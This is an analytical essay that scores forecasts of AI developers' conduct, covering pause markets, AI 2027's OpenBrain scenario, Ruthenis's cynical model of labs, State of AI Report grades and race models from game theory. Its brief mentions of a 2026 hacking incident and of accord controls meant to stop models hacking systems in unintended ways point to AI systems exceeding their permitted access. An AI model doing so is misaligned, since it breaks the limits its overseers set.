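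In May 2025, bettors on Manifold, a play-money betting site, gave a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause "capabilities R&D" before 2027, according to a list of related questions beside Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. The forecast scores 0.71 if a judge counts OpenAI's partial pauses of August and September 2026 as a pause in capabilities research, and 0.03 if the judge takes the phrase to mean all such research.

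These prices are weak evidence about incentives because bettors rarely give their reasons. A trader who has never heard of a race model can reach 13% by starting from the 8% baseline and adding a little for recent news.

### Bets on restraint

People also forecast whether developers would hold back or regulate themselves. In May 2023, Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) asked whether at least three labs would commit together to constrain their AI's capabilities before 2026. Forecasters gave it 10% in June 2025 and 0.5% that November, and it didn't happen. RyanBeck (2023), in *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies*, asked how many of the companies that published policies before the UK's AI summit would say by the end of 2024 that they intended to follow the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. Only one did. A company gives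 up almost nothing by stating this intention, so an incentive model that predicts companies will readily make such promises would have given too high a number.

A company's promise to hold back is also a forecast of its behavior, made by the people who know the company best. These forecasts have a mixed record. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind lasted until February 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI dropped its promise not to release any model above "medium" risk when it revised its framework in April 2025. But OpenAI paused when it found signs that Astra might be critical. Sam Altman wrote that "we always said we would take action" in such a case, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

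Axios called this "a bit of a script flip". Anthropic had the more cautious reputation, but it had just said that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. A forecast based on that reputation, that Anthropic would stop first, seemed to be wrong. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own training pause from that summer, so the order in which companies announce pauses may differ from the order in which they pause.

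### What *AI 2027* said companies would do

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario whose lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain as it races toward superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) assesses the part of the story set in 2025 and finds that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Those measures include coding scores, computing power and revenue, so the result doesn't test the scenario's view of how companies behave.

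The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors. The authors now think the leading American company was ahead by two months at most. One reader objected that they hadn't said which company was in front, and that different companies lead in different areas. The scenario was clearly wrong about competitive position, but it is hard to say what that implies about how developers behave, because formal models differ on whether a close rival makes a leader more reckless or more willing to slow down.

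The prediction most directly derived from incentives is that OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, because it wants to beat China and its American competitors. The forecasters commented that AI was helping a good deal with coding but less with other parts of research. They were assessing what AI systems could do rather than what the companies had chosen to work on. To find that out, an outsider would need the companies' budgets or staff lists.

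In the scenario, OpenBrain also develops its best model in private. Another reader, who admitted to speculating, estimated that in early 2026 staff were only about a month ahead of customers in the models they could use. The creator of a Manifold market on the scenario's predictions refused to include questions such as whether OpenAI has a secret model helping its researchers, because nobody could resolve them accurately. Claude Mythos Preview later allowed a better measurement. Anthropic had it for well over two months before ordinary customers got a model of the same class, a gap much closer to what the scenario described.

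The authors declined to take credit for correctly predicting that OpenBrain would have a written document of rules and goals for its models, noting that this was already true when they made the prediction.

*AI 2027* describes a fictional developer, OpenBrain, that withholds a model in early 2027. OpenBrain cites the model's dangers but really wants to concentrate on internal research. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview about nine months earlier than that and also cited danger. But it shared the model with about 200 organizations, whereas OpenBrain lets only a small circle know its model's full abilities. No public evidence shows whether Anthropic had the same hidden motive, so counting this as a correct forecast would credit *AI 2027* with predicting the motive as well as the act.

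Requiring the whole story to come true would be an unfair test. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says that vague statements are more likely to be true but that it is useful to work out specific possibilities in detail, even unlikely ones. If a story has ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Scoring each detail separately avoids this problem, but it requires a probability for each one, and the authors didn't give probabilities for most of OpenBrain's conduct.

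### Ruthenis's cynical model

Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI risk, made a much broader prediction in early 2026. He argued that safety staff, policies and promises do influence what a lab does, but that whenever one of them seriously conflicts with the lab's power or its ability to advance its models, the lab will bend or discard it. In his account, most employees and perhaps the leaders sincerely believe they are being responsible, and their beliefs adjust to whatever the lab does. Safety projects that take few resources continue because nobody has a reason to stop them.

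Ruthenis supported the model with past cases, including OpenAI's failure to give one of its safety teams the computing power it had promised and Anthropic's changes to its safety policy. Those cases helped inspire the model, so they can't also confirm it.

To his credit, he named the case that bothered him and said what would change his mind. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was still unresolved, and he put most of his probability on four outcomes:

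- Anthropic gives in immediately.
- The government compels it by law, and it complies.
- It appears to win, then abandons its restrictions little by little.
- It refuses, and the government destroys it.

None of these happened. Anthropic refused, lost the contract and was still a leading developer when it listed on the stock market that November. Ruthenis had said that he would think noticeably better of the company if it lost the partnership "at great cost" and survived as a frontier lab. Whether it met that condition depends on what counts as a great cost. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a market that tracks Anthropic's expected value at its listing fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion when the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk, then recovered within a day or two. The initial fall of about 14% is a better guide to the risk Anthropic took than the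 recovery, because the company had to decide before it knew about any recovery. A defender of the model can still cite the recovery as evidence that the refusal cost Anthropic little.

The model's weak point is the word "cheap". If any sacrifice counts as cheap once a lab has made it, the model can't be proved wrong. One reply to Ruthenis proposed a way to define the word in advance. It argued that a lab's scarcest resource is calendar time, so researchers resent a safety review that delays a release far more than losing 5% of their computing power. The cynical model should then predict that labs will give safety teams chips and staff but refuse to accept delays. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run is evidence against that version, though one delay by one company doesn't refute it.

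Ruthenis's model also covers the most popular incentive-based prediction, that companies will loosen their safety frameworks under competition. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so, and many people feel they predicted it. Scoring the prediction would require a forecast from before April 2025 that named a company and a deadline. A 2019 argument by Askell and colleagues suggests the same outcome, but they said explicitly that they were not making a forecast. A usable forecast today might be that by the end of 2027, at least two of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind will have revised their frameworks in ways that remove more obligations than they add. Someone who doesn't know which company wrote which text could count the obligations added and removed.

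### The record so far

The longest public scorecard of AI predictions comes from the annual *State of AI Report*, whose *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists all 69 predictions it has graded since 2018: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if partial hits count for nothing. Few of the 69 are about developers' conduct, and in those the graders have repeatedly checked only the action but given credit for the predicted motive as well. In 2018 the report predicted that a major research institution would stop publishing key work because of geopolitical concerns, and it later counted OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 toward a hit, although OpenAI said it was worried about malicious uses. In 2025 the report predicted that a major lab would return to open-sourcing its best models in order to win over the US administration. It graded this a hit because Poolside and Nvidia had released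 models and Reflection had promised to, which doesn't show what the companies were trying to achieve.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | State of AI Report | A major institution stops publishing key work | Geopolitical concerns | Graded a hit, but OpenAI gave a different reason |
| 2019 | State of AI Report | A major AI company substantially changes how it governs itself within a year | AI is becoming more powerful | Miss |
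| November 2020 | Online poll | An arms race before superintelligence | None | Nobody can settle it yet |
| May 2023 | Metaculus | Three labs jointly commit to constrain capabilities before 2026 (10% in June 2025) | None | Did not happen |
| September 2023 | jleibowich and will_aldred | A lab pauses a model before 2025 over dangerous capabilities | None | Did not happen |
| December 2023 | RyanBeck | Number of developers that say they will follow the G7 code | None | One |
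| March 2024 | Metaculus | A lab pauses all large training runs before 2026 (2.5% in mid-2025) | None | Did not happen |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | The leader is three to nine months ahead | Part of the scenario | Miss: two months at most |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | The leader concentrates on automating AI research | To beat China and American rivals | Plausible, but outsiders can't see the budgets |
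| May 2025 | Manifold | OpenAI voluntarily pauses capabilities research before 2027 (16%) | None | Depends on the definition |
| 2025 | State of AI Report | A major lab returns to open-sourcing its best models | To win over the US administration | Graded a hit, with no evidence of the motive |
| Early 2026 | Thane Ruthenis | Anthropic gives in to the Pentagon or does not survive | Labs protect their power | Miss |
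| June 2026 | Traders on Kalshi | A developer pauses any training or research before 2027 (13%) | None | Happened, by the contract's wording |

Three rows have both a probability and a reasonably clear outcome. Their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Answering 0% every time would have averaged 0.33. However, the forecasters' score depends heavily on how Kalshi interprets one word. If it decided that OpenAI's August pause didn't count, their average would drop to 0.01, close to a perfect score of 0.

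Most rows in the table that give an incentive as the reason have no probability, so nobody can score them. The table therefore doesn't show whether incentive models predict well or badly.

### Why hits are easy to overcount

People remember correct forecasts more readily than wrong ones. Many people said before August 2026 that no lab would ever stop alone, and few of them have published a list of their errors. The *State of AI Report* and the AI Futures Project deserve credit for publishing their misses, though both graded themselves. An outsider wrote *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard of the 2024 essay of that name, and stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. The scorecard finds one clear miss in the essay, the prediction that open-source models would fade. Companies decide whether to publish their models, so that miss belongs in a record of their conduct.

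Forecasts can also change what they describe. If two labs would each slow down if the other did, a widely believed forecast that both will race gives each a reason to race. A frightening forecast can instead encourage a slowdown. In July 2026, *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, published in Faster, Please! by a commentator who wants faster progress, listed the incentives that had made him doubt governments would do much to delay AI. He then took prediction markets as a hint that fear might slow it after all. If it does, forecasts of disaster will have helped to change the incentives, and the forecasts of both disaster and a race may look wrong.

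These forecasts are hard to test mainly because there are so few separate decisions to test them against. Ten questions about pauses in 2026 can give a forecaster far fewer than ten independent results, because one pause can lead to another. The August pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were linked in this way, since OpenAI's disclosure of its hacking incident led Anthropic to find its own. If the answers to ten questions have a correlation of 0.7 with one another, they carry about as much information as 1.4 independent answers. It takes around 40 independent results to distinguish a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who guesses at random.

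### Forecasts still open

Two questions expire at the end of 2026. One, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027*, stood at 10% in July, and the site listed a lack of incentives among the reasons to doubt a pledge. The limits Sam Altman proposed in November had no threshold, so they don't look specific enough to count. But Altman and Mark Zuckerberg did sign the White House accord, which says controls should keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways, and a generous judge might count that.

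The forecast on the other question is the most optimistic in the record. In May 2025, Manifold gave a 62% chance that OpenAI would announce it was cooperating with Google, Anthropic or Meta to reduce the race by 2027. The accord commits all four companies to meet and agree on safety standards, but it doesn't mention speed. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.14 if the question resolved yes and 0.38 if it resolved no.

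In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the labs, because it audits their safety work but leaves them free to choose their speed. This is difficult to disprove, because the prediction has no deadline and a defender can attribute any slowdown to something else. Anthropic's delay after the accord already has another explanation, the company's own security concerns. A comparison with companies that didn't sign could test the prediction. Gan would probably be wrong if, within two years, the signatories cut the share of computing power they devote to capability research by several percentage points more than similar non-signatories did.

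The model's bolder prediction is that labs speed up when all of them have to spend more on safety, because the lower danger makes racing more attractive. If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 10%, each raises its research share from 50% to 59%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 67.5%. At a safety share of 25%, research takes the remaining 75% and the labs stop serving customers altogether, which no company with investors would do. A realistic test would therefore look at small increases and check whether signatories that expand their safety work also expand capability research and devote less to serving customers.

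The last open forecast is about countries. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, conclude that incentives will keep favouring faster development until there are ways to coordinate that rest on a shared understanding of the risks. In their model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost *c*. A country whose rival holds back gains by accelerating when

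(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

With the invented values *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.3, the left side is 1.2. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1 and a coordination problem if *c* is 2. In both cases, a country that expects its rival to accelerate accelerates too, because it will suffer *c* either way.

A second version of the model weakens the forecast. In this version, the countries keep earning from ordinary AI until AGI arrives, and each sticks to one pace throughout. With *c* = 1 again and a 10% chance of AGI arriving in each round, joint restraint is stable if a country earns just 0.02 more per round by holding back along with its rival than by accelerating alone. If the chance of arrival is 50%, it has to earn 0.2 more. When AGI is distant, a small commercial advantage for careful products could therefore end the race without a treaty.

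Abraham and colleagues draw a conclusion about incentives, which nobody can observe, so testing it requires restating it as a claim about behavior. One version is that neither the United States nor China will limit the speed of its leading developers until each can verify what the other is doing. A binding cap on training in either country without such verification would disprove this claim. The pauses of 2026 don't count against it because, under the model's assumptions, governments set the pace and companies follow.

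The *State of AI Report* has nine open forecasts for 2027. The one most directly about what developers do is that American labs will officially launch products to help others defend themselves against advanced AI. In April 2026, Anthropic was already giving selected defenders early access to its best hacking model. Unless the report specifies how an official launch differs from such early access, its graders will easily be able to mark the forecast correct.
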